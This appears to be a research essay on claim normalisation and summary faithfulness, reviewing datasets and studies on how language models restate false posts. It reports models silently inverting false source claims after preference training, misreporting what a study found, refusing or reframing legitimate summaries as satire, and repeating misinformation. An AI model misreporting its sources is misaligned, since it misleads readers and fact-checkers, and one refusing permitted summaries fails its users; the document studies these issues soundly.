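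If a post probably came with a picture, the model had to begin with "Photo shows" or "Video shows". Fact-checkers often use this form, and Sharma and colleagues quote the reference claim "Photo shows Volodymyr Zelensky holding a jersey featuring a swastika". A photo can't show what was never there, so "shows" commits the writer much as "reveals" does. The writer of that sentence has said that the jersey had a swastika on it, while "A post says that this photo shows" would leave open whether it did.

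Other teams' prompts encourage assertion less obviously. Sharma and colleagues asked for "The single main factual crisp claim" in 10 to 15 words and told the model to add nothing of its own. *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) likewise used a prompt for a clear, concise claim with no additional information. The word "factual" is ambiguous. Sundriyal and colleagues use it for statements that someone can verify or disprove, including false ones, but in everyday English a factual statement is a true one. The everyday sense could lead a model to write more confidently, though none of these teams tested this.

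Fact-checkers treat their headlines differently from their claim fields. Full Fact's *Fact checks*, a research-based checklist, recommends that every headline contain both the claim and a clear verdict on it where possible. It also recommends that headlines avoid questions and give the answer that the writer wants people to remember. Poynter (2016) complained that early headlines about one of Donald Trump's tweets repeated his assertion without indicating that the facts didn't support it, and warned that neutral coverage of false claims could confuse people further. By these standards, a prompt for a headline without a verdict combines the bare wording of a database field with the style of a text that people read on its own.

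### Three examples from the datasets

In the cases so far, the problem was a missing label or a faulty prompt. But some of the reference claims would give even a reader who sees the label a false belief about the post.

The root canal post in CLAN attacks an alternative cancer clinic. Its author writes that "#Hope4Cancer says #RootCanal causes #CANCER", describes the clinic's solution as ripping out patients' teeth, and calls the people responsible "Monsters". The closing tags include #FalseHope4Cancer and #ProtectCancerPatients. The word "says" attributes the claim to the clinic, and everything else in the post condemns it. The two reference claims are "Having a root canal can cause cancer" and "Root canal treatment causes cancer". The first is weaker because it has "can", but neither mentions the clinic or shows that the author objects.

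Both are fine as items on a fact-checker's list, because the fact-checker needs to find out whether root canals cause cancer. But it is wrong to describe either one as the claim this post makes, which is how most of the prompts define the task. The post's author reported the claim in order to oppose it, so the post is counterspeech. Labelling it "claim made in this post" would mean that the person displaying the claim no longer endorses it, but would attribute that endorsement to someone who had explicitly refused to give it. If a platform then matched the post to a fact-check and marked it false, it would be punishing a critic of the clinic. A label like "claim discussed in this post" would be accurate.

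Sundriyal and colleagues removed hashtags when they cleaned their data. If they removed whole tags and not just the # signs, this post would have lost the clinic's name and the accusation of false hope, and even a good model might have done poorly on it.

The aluminium post is about cooking with foil. Its author writes that research has found some of the metal can get into food, and that raised levels of aluminium in the body "have been linked to" osteoporosis and Alzheimer's disease. The reference claim is "Cooking in Aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's Disease."

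The reference changes "linked to" to "causes", although two things can be linked without either causing the other. It also adds a step missing from the post. The post has one sentence about metal getting into food and another about metal in the body, but its author never says that cooking with foil raises the body's level enough to matter. Most readers will infer this, and the author surely meant them to, so a fact-checker can defend the stronger sentence as the message that people take away. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allowed a similar change when a claim was too vague to investigate and the fact-checking article had dealt with a more specific version.

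But a verdict of "false" on the stronger sentence doesn't automatically apply to the post, whose author made two weaker statements that might each pass a fact-check. Van de Sande and colleagues raise a related worry about free speech, that treating every hedged version of a falsehood as misinformation could restrict legitimate discussion. This pair also comes from the training set, so a model fine-tuned on it is trained to restate a link as a cause. The argument from context doesn't make that harmless, because a reader who sees the label "to be checked" learns that the sentence may be untrue, but not that nobody had put it so strongly before.

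The third example comes from the 2025 dataset, mCLAN. In an English post, a social-media user invites readers to "consider" that 40 years of research have produced no vaccine for HIV, at least 100 years have produced none for cancer, and ongoing research has produced none for the common cold. The post ends, "Less than a year for a Covid vaccine?" The reference claim is that "Vaccines for HIV, cold, and cancer should deter you" from having the Covid vaccine.

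Turning the question into a statement is defensible here, because the question is rhetorical. The content of the reference is stranger, because it presupposes that those vaccines exist when the author's whole point was that they don't. It also isn't the factual statement that the task calls for, since "should deter you" is advice addressed to the reader. Someone who saw it without a label would be reading advice not to get vaccinated, with no indication of who was giving it. A fact-checker could more usefully have written "Covid vaccines are unsafe because scientists developed them in under a year", which is still bare and still an interpretation, but can be checked.

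I chose these three examples from many thousands because their errors are instructive, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Wilder and colleagues, who read some of the data, found that sarcasm was common. They discuss a post that gives a senator's salary as $174,000, points to a picture of Joe Biden's house and adds "seems legit". The reference claim is that Biden lives in a large estate "bought on a senator's salary", which the post's author was sarcastically denying. One of their prompts produced the plain statement that a senator earns $174,000. Another produced a comment that owning the home on that salary doesn't add up, with the post described as a tongue-in-cheek critique. They thought the first output was easier to check and the second was closer to what the post's author meant.

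### When the argument holds

The argument from context holds for a fact-checker working through a queue, a model whose prompt asks whether the claim is true, and a member of the public who sees the claim next to its rating. In those settings, a bare sentence presents the claim as something to be judged and does not endorse it. If the post's author opposed the claim, the label must also avoid attributing it to the author.

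The argument fails when the sentence reaches someone by itself, in a search result, a feed or a chatbot's source material. Labelling it a "normalised claim" wouldn't help much, because few people outside the field know the term. The argument also fails when a developer asks for a news headline and publishes the output as a summary of the post, because readers of a summary have no reason to think anyone will check the claim.

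Developers could keep the bare version for matching and verification and show the public the attributed one. The record about plastic straws already contains both, though Full Fact recommended the bare one for display.

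## Faithfulness to the source and truth about the world

A model can avoid endorsing a false claim by changing it. If a clinic posts that root canal treatment causes cancer and the model restates this as "Root canal treatment does not cause cancer", the reader sees a true sentence but never learns that the clinic said the opposite.

We need two standards to judge that sentence. Faithfulness is agreement between a restatement and its source, whether or not the source is true. Factual accuracy is agreement between a restatement and the world. A faithful restatement of a true post is normally accurate as well, so people easily treat the two as one. A false post separates them:

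| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer." | "Root canal treatment causes cancer." |
| **Unfaithful** | "Root canal treatment does not cause cancer." | "Root canal treatment causes baldness." |

The sentence at the bottom left is a silent correction, because the model has changed a false claim without telling the reader. An open correction, such as "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer. It does not", is accurate and still lets the reader know what the clinic said.

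The top row shows why faithfulness to a false source doesn't require endorsing it. Both sentences are faithful to the post, but only the bare one commits its author to the claim. A model instructed to "be faithful" could therefore write either sentence.

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) express faithfulness in logical notation. D is the source document, E is knowledge about the world, s is a sentence of the summary, and ⊨ means "entails".

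- If D ⊨ s, the source supports the sentence.
- If D ⊨ ¬s, the sentence contradicts the source.
- If D does not entail s but D and E together do, the sentence is "Out-Dependent", meaning that it follows only with outside knowledge.
- If none of these holds, the model has fabricated the sentence.

Their example of an Out-Dependent sentence is about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The source mentions his six green jackets, while the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters, which readers can infer only if they know that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9% of the model-written sentences they examined were Out-Dependent.

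The definitions assume that D and E never contradict each other. Without this assumption they fail, because in standard logic contradictory premises entail every statement. If D is the clinic's post and E is medical knowledge, even "Root canal treatment causes baldness" counts as Out-Dependent. The assumption is harmless when the sources are true, but it excludes every false post from the definitions.

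### One document with two claims

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested the case that this assumption leaves out. Their dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template of about 264 words, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One contains a claim that models agree with, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other contains a conflicting claim, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Because only the claim differs, it must be the reason for any difference in how a model treats the two documents.

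Of the 940 pairs, 386 concern "safety", the researchers' term for health and science misinformation and stereotypes about social groups. Another 248 concern plain facts and mathematics. The remaining 306 are controls on contested questions, such as whether sex education should teach only abstinence, and "true" and "false" hardly apply to them.

The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, saved versions of a model from particular stages of its training. Most were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The direct prompt asked only for a one-sentence summary. A model judge then sorted each output into one of eight behaviours. The table illustrates these behaviours with a document that falsely claims a major study has confirmed that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

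| Behaviour | Illustration | Score | Stance on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B1, faithful** | "A major study confirmed that the MMR vaccine causes autism." | Success | Endorses it, on the usual reading of "confirmed" |
| **B2\*, transparent disclaimer** | The same, then "[Note: this contradicts established evidence.]" | Success | Rejects it |
| **B3, hedging** | "A study claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism." | Failure | Reports it |
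| **B4, editorial labelling** | "A study falsely claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism." | Failure | Rejects it |
| **B5, appended correction** | "A study confirmed that the MMR vaccine causes autism. However, research shows no link." | Failure | Rejects it |
| **B6, interpretive reframing** | "This satire imagines a study linking the MMR vaccine to autism." | Failure | Treats it as fiction |
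| **B7, refusal** | "I can't summarise this document." | Failure | None |
| **B8, silent inversion** | "A major study found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism." | Failure | Asserts the opposite |

The main measure, FaithGap, is the share of faithful summaries for claims the models agree with, minus the share for conflicting claims. On the direct prompt, it ranged from 3.8 percentage points for a small Tulu-3 model without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 30.7 points for the safety documents, 16.8 for facts and mathematics, and close to zero for the contested questions. Models evidently depart from a source when they are confident it is wrong.

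These gaps are large, but even the least faithful checkpoint reported 65% of the conflicting documents as written. The behaviours behind the gaps also differ. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting safety documents and inverted only 1.3%. It was faithful to 87.5% of the false health and science documents but to only 25.2% of the stereotypes. So the largest gap on the direct prompt comes mainly from Claude openly declining to repeat stereotypes, rather than covertly rewriting medical claims.

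Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, though, and training seems to matter more. The gap grew with size in several families, for example from 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to 26.1 in the 70-billion version. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both had smaller gaps than the larger Llama, and in Tulu-3, before preference training, the bigger model had the smaller gap.

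### Silent inversion after preference training

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The most common method in this study was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

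Tulu-3 is useful here because its developers published checkpoints from each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version was faithful to 90.9% of the conflicting safety documents and silently inverted 6.2%. After DPO, it was faithful to 36.3% and inverted 46.9%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, inversions rose from 10.1% to 37.8%. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program can check, made little difference.

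GPT-4o summarized a document claiming that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, but its summary stated that an international study had found no evidence of harm. The reader gains a more accurate belief about same-sex parents but a false one about the study, which reached the opposite conclusion. A silent correction that names its source is therefore inaccurate, because it misreports what that source found.

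Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have revealed the change. Their figures for the larger Tulu-3 don't support this claim about hedges. The model seldom hedged before DPO, and its hedging rose slightly afterward, from 2.3% to 4.9%. DPO instead changed how often the model inverted claims.

The cause is only partly clear. The researchers suspect that preference data label faithful summaries of harmful claims as bad answers. Removing safety data from an 8-billion-parameter model's training reduced its gap on safety documents after DPO only from 40.4 to 32.9 points. They also tested Tulu-3's reward model, which scores answers for use in training. It scored the faithful answer higher for 97.4% of the contested questions, 50% of the health misinformation, and only 23.1% of simple factual errors such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. Training on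 such scores would do little to encourage a model to report false health claims faithfully.

The most direct evidence is that the gap halved, from 21.6 points to 10.7, when the researchers repeated DPO with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting document. They didn't measure whether the resulting model had become less safe in other ways.

### When "confirmed" becomes "claims"

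The judge's instructions define hedging as weakening the claim, for example by replacing "confirmed" with "claims". But they also list "according to the document" and "the passage states" as hedges. These are different changes:

- "A study claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism" weakens what the source said about the study. The reader can no longer tell that the source presented the result as settled.
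- "According to the document, a study confirmed that the MMR vaccine causes autism" weakens nothing. It keeps "confirmed" and adds who is vouching for it.

A writer could add "but the document is wrong" to the second sentence without contradicting herself, so it reports the claim at full strength without endorsing it. A faithful restatement of a false source should do this, yet the sentence fails under the judge's instructions. The sentence rewarded under those instructions, "A study confirmed that the MMR vaccine causes autism", would normally lead a reader to think that the vaccine causes autism.

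The instructions are also inconsistent. Their example of a transparent disclaimer, which counts as a success, uses the verb "claims" and adds a note in brackets. Without the note, the same sentence would count as hedging, which is a failure. An appended correction that begins with "However" also counts as a failure, although it gives the reader much the same information as the bracketed note. Five people who labelled 100 outputs agreed almost perfectly with the model judge, but they used the same definitions, so their agreement doesn't show that the definitions are right.

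This matters less for FaithGap than one might expect, because a model that credited every claim to its document would lose marks on both halves of each pair and have a gap of zero. GPT-4o and the Tulu-3 70B model would also still show gaps under a more generous definition, since hedging was a small part of the problem in the paired documents. GPT-4o failed on 21.4% of the conflicting documents and hedged on 6.0%. The Tulu-3 model failed on 34.5% after DPO and hedged on 3.6%.

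Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, which averaged 38 words. On the direct prompt, the models failed on 37.2% to 45.7% of the posts. About two thirds of those failures were hedges, and if all of them are accepted, the average failure rate falls from 41% to about 13%. The true figure probably lies in between, because some hedges weaken a post's claim and others only credit it to its author. The published results don't separate the two.

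The researchers call these rates a lower bound on how often models override a source because of their training. That doesn't follow, because the posts had no true counterparts, and a model that writes "The post claims that" about everything would fail on all of them. The study of real posts can show how models restate false claims, but not whether they would restate true ones differently.

Silent inversion almost disappeared on the real posts, occurring in two of 4,592 outputs. The researchers had left out Tulu-3, but that explains only part of the drop, because other models also inverted less with the same prompt. Llama-3.1-70B inverted 24.6% of the conflicting safety documents but 0.3% of the posts, and GPT-4o inverted 14.8% of the documents and none of the posts. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that claims in informal posts are worded less forcefully, so models soften them instead of reversing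 them. The posts were also much shorter and covered a narrower range of subjects, so style may not be the whole explanation.

### Asking for a faithful summary

Zahraei and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling fifteen checkpoints to report only what is in the document and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. The researchers concluded that prompting doesn't solve the problem. Faithfulness to the conflicting documents improved for ten checkpoints, stayed the same for one and fell for four.

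However, the prompt nearly worked for two of the best-known models. GPT-4o rose from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3 from 83.2% to 97.0%, while Claude rose only from 66.7% to 75.5%. GPT-4o still occasionally inverted a claim. For example, one document asserted that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, and the summary described a study that found no evidence for this.

Such an instruction can make a model less faithful, as it did with Gemma-3 12B. On the direct prompt, the model often restated a stereotype and openly disagreed with it in a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The new prompt forbade judgements, so the disclaimers disappeared, and the model's faithfulness on stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

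Asking models to reason before summarising had opposite effects on the two kinds of source. On the paired documents, it widened the gap for Llama-3.1-70B from 26.1 points to 40.7. On the Reddit posts, it lowered the average failure rate from about 41% to 30.5%, largely because the models hedged less. A prompt tested on formal documents may therefore not have the same effect on posts.

### Toasters and toxins in clinical trials

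In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found models repeating what they disbelieve, the reverse of the worry discussed so far. They took 203 questions that medical experts had answered by reviewing clinical trials. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. They then replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, contains 809 altered questions.

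Nine models were more likely to answer "uncertain" when they saw only the question than when they also saw the altered trial reports. With the reports, they mostly reasoned as though the treatment were real. In the report of one HIV trial, the word "ladder" replaced mentions of starting treatment on the day of testing. Llama-3.1-8B reported that more people in the "ladder group" had started treatment within a year, 80% against 72%. When the models had the evidence, up to 80% of their answers about toxic substances gave no sign that anything was wrong.

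Telling the models to be sceptical had little effect. With that instruction, every model's share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Warnings from a second model about implausible evidence helped only slightly. Mo and colleagues also traced how one small model's internal representation of "toaster" changed over the course of a text. After about six mentions, it resembled the representation of a medical treatment. This case study covered only one word, but it fits the idea that context gradually overrides a model's prior knowledge.

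The results are alarming for anyone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice, but they don't clearly show that the models endorsed the claims. A question that begins "Given these studies" is about what the studies found, so "higher" may be the correct answer. Mo and colleagues measured whether models expressed doubt, not whether they attributed the findings to the trials. For 46.3% of the original questions, the right answer was "no difference", so a model could follow the evidence without recommending anything. Someone who reads about a "ladder group" in an otherwise normal trial might also reasonably think "ladder" was the name of a programme, though it is much harder to excuse a model that accepts "cocaine (toxic dose)" as a treatment.

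### False premises hidden in questions

In MedCounterFact, the models had documents that supported the absurd conclusion. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) tests models without such documents. Its benchmark, ECHOMIST, contains 2,691 queries that involve false claims, taken from chatbot logs and social media or generated by a model from those examples. In 2,085 of them, the user takes the claim for granted. For example, someone who asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation assumes that the towers emit harmful radiation. A model that recommends a distance accepts this claim and so endorses it, even if it never states it.

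The researchers tested fifteen models, all from early 2025 or earlier, and used a model judge to score the answers from 1 (reinforces the claim) to 5 (identifies and fully corrects it). Llama-3.1-70B reinforced the false claim in 57% of its answers, GPT-4 in 37.3%, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the fifteen, in 25.8%. All the models did much better when a user asked directly whether the claim was true.

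Ignorance explains only part of this, since Llama-3.1-70B correctly judged 81.8% of claims as true or false in a separate multiple-choice test. But models did challenge a false premise less often when they were less certain about the claim. On claims that first circulated in 2025, after most of the models had finished training, most models reinforced the falsehood in more than 70% of their answers.

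### Why the results differ

The findings of the two 2026 studies conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the two models tested in both, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, usually accepted the source in each. They accepted absurd trial evidence in MedCounterFact, and in FaithConflict they reported 89.9% and 86.8% of the conflicting documents as written.

The researchers also defined failure in opposite ways. Suppose a model writes, "The trials found that heroin improved the outcome. However, heroin is dangerous." Mo and colleagues would welcome the doubt, while the FaithConflict judge would probably mark the added correction as unfaithful. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as failure, and would remain even if every model behaved identically.

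Yet behaviour does differ, even within one model. Llama-3.1-70B reinforced most of the hidden premises in ECHOMIST but reversed the claims of about a quarter of the safety documents in FaithConflict without saying so. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A one-sentence summary has to state the document's central claim, so the model must deal with it, whereas a question about distances from a 5G tower draws the model's attention away from the false premise. Models don't always defer when they answer questions, though. Zahraei and colleagues also asked what each study had concluded, and the open models still had an average gap of 30.6 points on the safety documents.

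The style of the source may matter too. The FaithConflict documents state a conclusion with almost no data, and at least one model's output mentioned this. MedCounterFact uses real trial reports, with methods and results, and changes a single term. It may also matter whether a falsehood has been publicly debunked. Many people have debunked the claim that vaccines cause autism, so training data contain plenty of examples of how to respond to it, whereas nobody has needed to debunk bowling balls as a medical treatment. Neither study tested this last explanation.

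Training that helps a model challenge false claims may also make it restate them less faithfully. In ECHOMIST, Tulu-3 challenged false premises more often than Llama-3.1, its base model, and Guo and colleagues credit training data that included false-premise questions. In FaithConflict, Tulu-3 was among the models that most often inverted claims after DPO. A tendency to resist falsehoods would explain both results, but no one has tested whether the same training data caused them.

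Confidence is the hardest factor to fit in. It explains the near-zero gap on contested questions and the poor results on new claims in ECHOMIST. But models surely know that mustard gas is not a medicine, and they accepted it as one anyway. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same models the same false claims in the form of posts, trial reports and hidden premises, and include newer models. Zahraei and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on some additional tasks but got no usable output, so none of these results covers the leading models of late 2026.

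### Reporting the source or protecting the reader

Zahraei and colleagues believe that a model asked to report a source should report it as written. One of their examples is a program that extracts information from clinical notes. A patient's account of her symptoms may conflict with medical knowledge, but the doctor needs to know what she said. Fact-checkers also need to know what the source said. If a model changes "The MMR vaccine causes autism" into its opposite, the fact-checker receives a true statement and sees nothing to check, while the original post keeps circulating.

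A model that protects readers from claims it judges false will also keep some true claims from them, because its judgment can be wrong. When Claude had to reason before summarising, it was faithful to only 42.4% of the documents whose claims it should have agreed with, because it often treated them as fiction or satire.

One reason to protect readers is that they may act on a fluent summary of a false health claim if it carries no warning. Mo and colleagues decline to say how models should respond in every case, but they note that people increasingly take health questions to chatbots first, and that a doctor shown evidence for heroin as a treatment would question it. Repeating a stereotype can be hurtful even when the summary names the speaker, so an open refusal is sometimes defensible.

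Zahraei and colleagues try to distinguish requests to report a source from requests for advice, such as "should I drink bleach?", where they agree that a model should intervene. The distinction is useful, but someone who asks for a report may also be looking for advice. A parent who asks for a summary of a post about vaccines may be deciding whether to vaccinate a child.

A restatement that names the speaker and adds a separate correction gives that parent what both sides want. Silent correction serves neither side well, because a parent who later sees the original post will have had no warning that it is false. The choice is harder when there is no room for a correction or the model isn't reliable enough to make one. A fact-checker doesn't need the correction, because judging the claim is the fact-checker's job. The parent may have nobody else to ask, and if the claim is new, the model may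 not have the information to correct it. It can still name the speaker and add that it could not check the claim.

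## How attribution and doubt are lost

Naming the speaker takes only a few words, such as "a clinic says that", yet models leave these phrases out even when nobody has asked them to.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, saw this happen in a test of document tools for journalists. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents a user uploads and cites them. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for testimony from one court case, with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT had a limit of 100. They collected 40 answers in July and August 2025.

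One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of the 40 contained at least one unsupported statement: six of Gemini's 15, four of ChatGPT's 10 and two of NotebookLM's 15. (The paper's text swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but its percentages are right.) Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, a tool added a confident description of a document, such as that it was "written for a general audience", or made a change that the researchers call attribution drift. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and worries quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Some sentences hedged with "is seen as" but didn't say who held that view.

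The researchers describe attribution drift but don't count how often it happens. Two of their five questions also asked for arguments. If "TikTok endangers national security" appears under the heading "Arguments for a ban", readers can tell from the heading that it is one side's argument, but an annotator who judges one sentence at a time could miss that. The material was also opinion about a single dispute, with no false claims planted in it. Still, the tools left out who was speaking even though nobody had imposed a word limit or asked for a bare claim, which are pressures that claim normalisation adds.

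Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's better score to its citations and advise newsrooms to prefer tools that cite. But the gap between NotebookLM and Gemini is only four answers, and they concede that the tools differ in other ways. A citation is also a poor substitute for attribution. The sentence "TikTok endangers national security [3]" still asserts the danger, and readers learn that a senator made the claim only if they open document 3. Attribution drift appeared in the tool with citations as well as in those without.

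### Five ways to lose a speaker or a doubt

Claim normalisation and fact-checking add demands of their own, and each gives a model a reason to drop the speaker or harden the claim.

| Cause | Before | After | Do models do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word limit** | "A post on Facebook claims that cyanocobalamin, the most common form of vitamin B12, is toxic." | "Cyanocobalamin, the most common form of vitamin B12, is toxic." | Plausible |
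| **Self-contained statement** | "They told me it causes cancer." | "Root canal treatment causes cancer." | Plausible; human annotators do it on instruction |
| **Splitting into single facts** | "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer and that pulling the tooth is safer." | "Pulling the tooth is safer." | Partly demonstrated |
| **Stronger verb** | "Raised levels of aluminium have been linked to Alzheimer's disease." | "Aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease." | Plausible; demonstrated in a fact-checker's claim |
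| **Question into statement** | "Does root canal treatment cause cancer?" | "Root canal treatment causes cancer." | Plausible; human annotators do it on instruction |

A length limit can lead a model to omit the speaker, but it seldom forces the model to do so. The first sentence about cyanocobalamin has 16 words, one more than Sharma and colleagues allowed in their prompt for a claim of 10 to 15 words. Removing the speaker is the easiest way to shorten it because the sentence about the vitamin stays intact. However, "A clinic in Ohio says that root canal treatment causes cancer" has only 11 words and would also fit within the 75 characters that Google recommends. In the Reddit test by Zahraei and colleagues, more than a quarter of the one-sentence summaries hedged the claim or credited it to the post. The prompts with tight limits usually contained other instructions that discouraged attribution,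 and no study described here has varied the limit alone.

Requiring a self-contained statement can also lead a model to drop the attribution. A reader who has only "They told me it causes cancer" can't tell who "they" are or what "it" is. The rest of the post may explain "it" but never identify "they", so the simplest way for a model to remove every unclear word is to leave out the speaker. This goes against the usual definition of a self-contained claim, which *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) summarises as one that makes sense without its context and keeps the meaning it had there. "Root canal treatment causes cancer" meets only the first requirement.

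Metropolitansky and Larson propose a practical test of whether missing context matters, which is to restore it and see whether a fact-checker's verdict changes. By that standard, the speaker matters, because "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" is true and "Root canal treatment causes cancer" is false. Their formal version of the test can't handle this pair, however, because it requires the fuller sentence to entail the shorter one, and a claim isn't necessarily true because somebody said it. The best direct evidence for this mechanism comes from the human annotators of AVeriTeC, who deleted speakers because they were instructed to.

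The most relevant measurements concern splitting. Many fact-checking systems break a long text into single facts and check each one separately. When one reporting verb governs two clauses, a careless split keeps the verb with the first clause and turns the second into a claim with no speaker. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods of extracting claims on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for every method. A language model then judged whether each extracted claim followed from its source. Under the judge's instructions, a claim that had lost its speaker normally failed.

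The failure rate was 10.9% for the DnD method, which splits sentences and makes the pieces self-contained in a single prompt. It was 3.4% for SAFE, 1.0% for the researchers' own method, Claimify, and 0.8% for VeriScore. These figures count every kind of unsupported claim, including ones unrelated to speakers, so they are roughly an upper limit on lost attribution in that material. Even with DnD, most claims were faithful.

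A fact-checker changed "linked to" into "causes" in CLAN's aluminium pair. A model may learn to make this change from such examples, and it may also use "causes" because the word is shorter and makes the claim easier to disprove. Hagar and colleagues report that their tools made the same kind of error by turning tentative statements into definite ones, but they give no example of "linked to" becoming "causes".

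Normalising a question turns it into a statement, because a normalised claim has to be true or false. The AVeriTeC annotators and the fact-checker who handled the HIV vaccine post both made this change. It does little harm to a rhetorical question, but if somebody sincerely asks whether root canals cause cancer, the statement gives an answer they did not yet have. Some systems avoid the problem by leaving questions out, including Factcheck-GPT, which Metropolitansky and Larson also tested and which classes questions as non-claims.

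### Systems designed to keep the speaker

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, processes an answer one sentence at a time. The model first discards anything that nobody could verify, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally splits what remains into single facts. In their instructions for the last stage, the researchers call it "critical" to keep the information that somebody said or did something. For example, they list "John highlights the importance of transparent communication" as a correct output and "transparent communication is important" as an error.

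Deciding where John's statement ends is harder. The sentence goes on to mention Project Alpha, "which aims to double customer satisfaction", and the researchers tell the model to treat that clause as a separate fact because John probably didn't say it. Applied to "The clinic warns against root canals, which cause cancer", the same reasoning would produce the false claim that root canals cause cancer, with no attribution to the clinic. Elsewhere in the instructions, the researchers call a similar clause ambiguous because it could give either the speaker's view or the writer's, and they tell the model to drop the whole sentence.

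Dropping an ambiguous sentence prevents a false attribution, but it can also remove a claim that needs checking. Suppose a post says, "Root canals, as Dr Lee points out, cause cancer." A reader can't be sure whether the author is asserting the link or only reporting Dr Lee's view. Claimify would probably discard the sentence, and with it the one claim in the post that a fact-checker needs to see.

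The judge that measured the failure rates had to ignore phrases such as "According to [citation]" and "Based on the search results", so a claim that lost one of them could still pass. This rule suits a chatbot's answer, in which citations usually support what the chatbot itself is asserting, but it would be wrong if the cited page were a hoax. The format of the final output is more helpful for false posts. Each fact ends with the words "true or false?", because Metropolitansky and Larson assume that every fact-checker will receive only one fact and no context. Since this label is part of the sentence, it stays with the fact when it is copied.

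In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to do similar work. They tell it to treat "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculation. Before splitting a sentence, the model must list the relationships between its parts and then preserve them in the output. Attribution is first on the list of possible relationships.

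The training rewards this only weakly. A model judge scores every extracted claim on a checklist, where the presence of needed qualifiers has a weight of 0.15. Attribution shares that item with time, place and conditions. Usefulness for finding evidence has a weight of 0.40. If the model splits a sentence into four claims and forgets the speaker in one, with no other fault, that claim scores 0.85 instead of 1. The researchers combine the four scores as a geometric mean:

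(1 × 1 × 1 × 0.85)^(1/4) ≈ 0.96

The checklist is also only one of three equally weighted parts of the reward, so the penalty is very small. In one published example, the trained model listed "Attribution" as a relationship in a sentence about a musician who was a protégé of King Tubby, although the sentence doesn't report anyone saying anything. One error is weak evidence, but it suggests that even when the label is right, the model may not have identified a speaker.

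A false claim can mislead readers even when it is perfectly attributed. An accurate checker will mark "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" as supported, since the clinic did say so, but a website that displayed the sentence with a green tick would mislead visitors about whether the treatment causes cancer.

### Falsehoods repeated by public chatbots

In most audits of public products, the auditors ask a question, and the product searches the web, chooses some pages and writes an answer. A false answer may come from bad search results, poor judgement or a failure to say who made the claim, and the auditors don't separate these causes. A good summary can also be a poor answer. "A pro-Kremlin site says that thousands of soldiers have deserted" would be a good summary of an article on that site, but a poor answer to someone who asked whether the soldiers had deserted. The audits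 can therefore show that products pass falsehoods on to the public, but not how often a product would endorse a false post that somebody pasted in and asked it to shorten.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots with false claims from its own database. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), it tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims then spreading online. They repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August 2025 the average was about 35%, ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, according to Euronews (2025). Each test used claims from current news, so the lower figure may reflect easier claims as much as better chatbots.

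In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested Claude separately for NewsGuard after it had done best in seven successive audits. In late April 2026, they gave the free version 20 false claims, ten from pro-Kremlin sources and ten from pro-Iran ones. They worded each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. In answer to the two kinds of question, Claude repeated the falsehood three times out of 20 for the pro-Kremlin claims and four times out of 20 for the pro-Iran claims. It also complied with two of the ten malicious pro-Kremlin requests and none of the pro-Iran ones.

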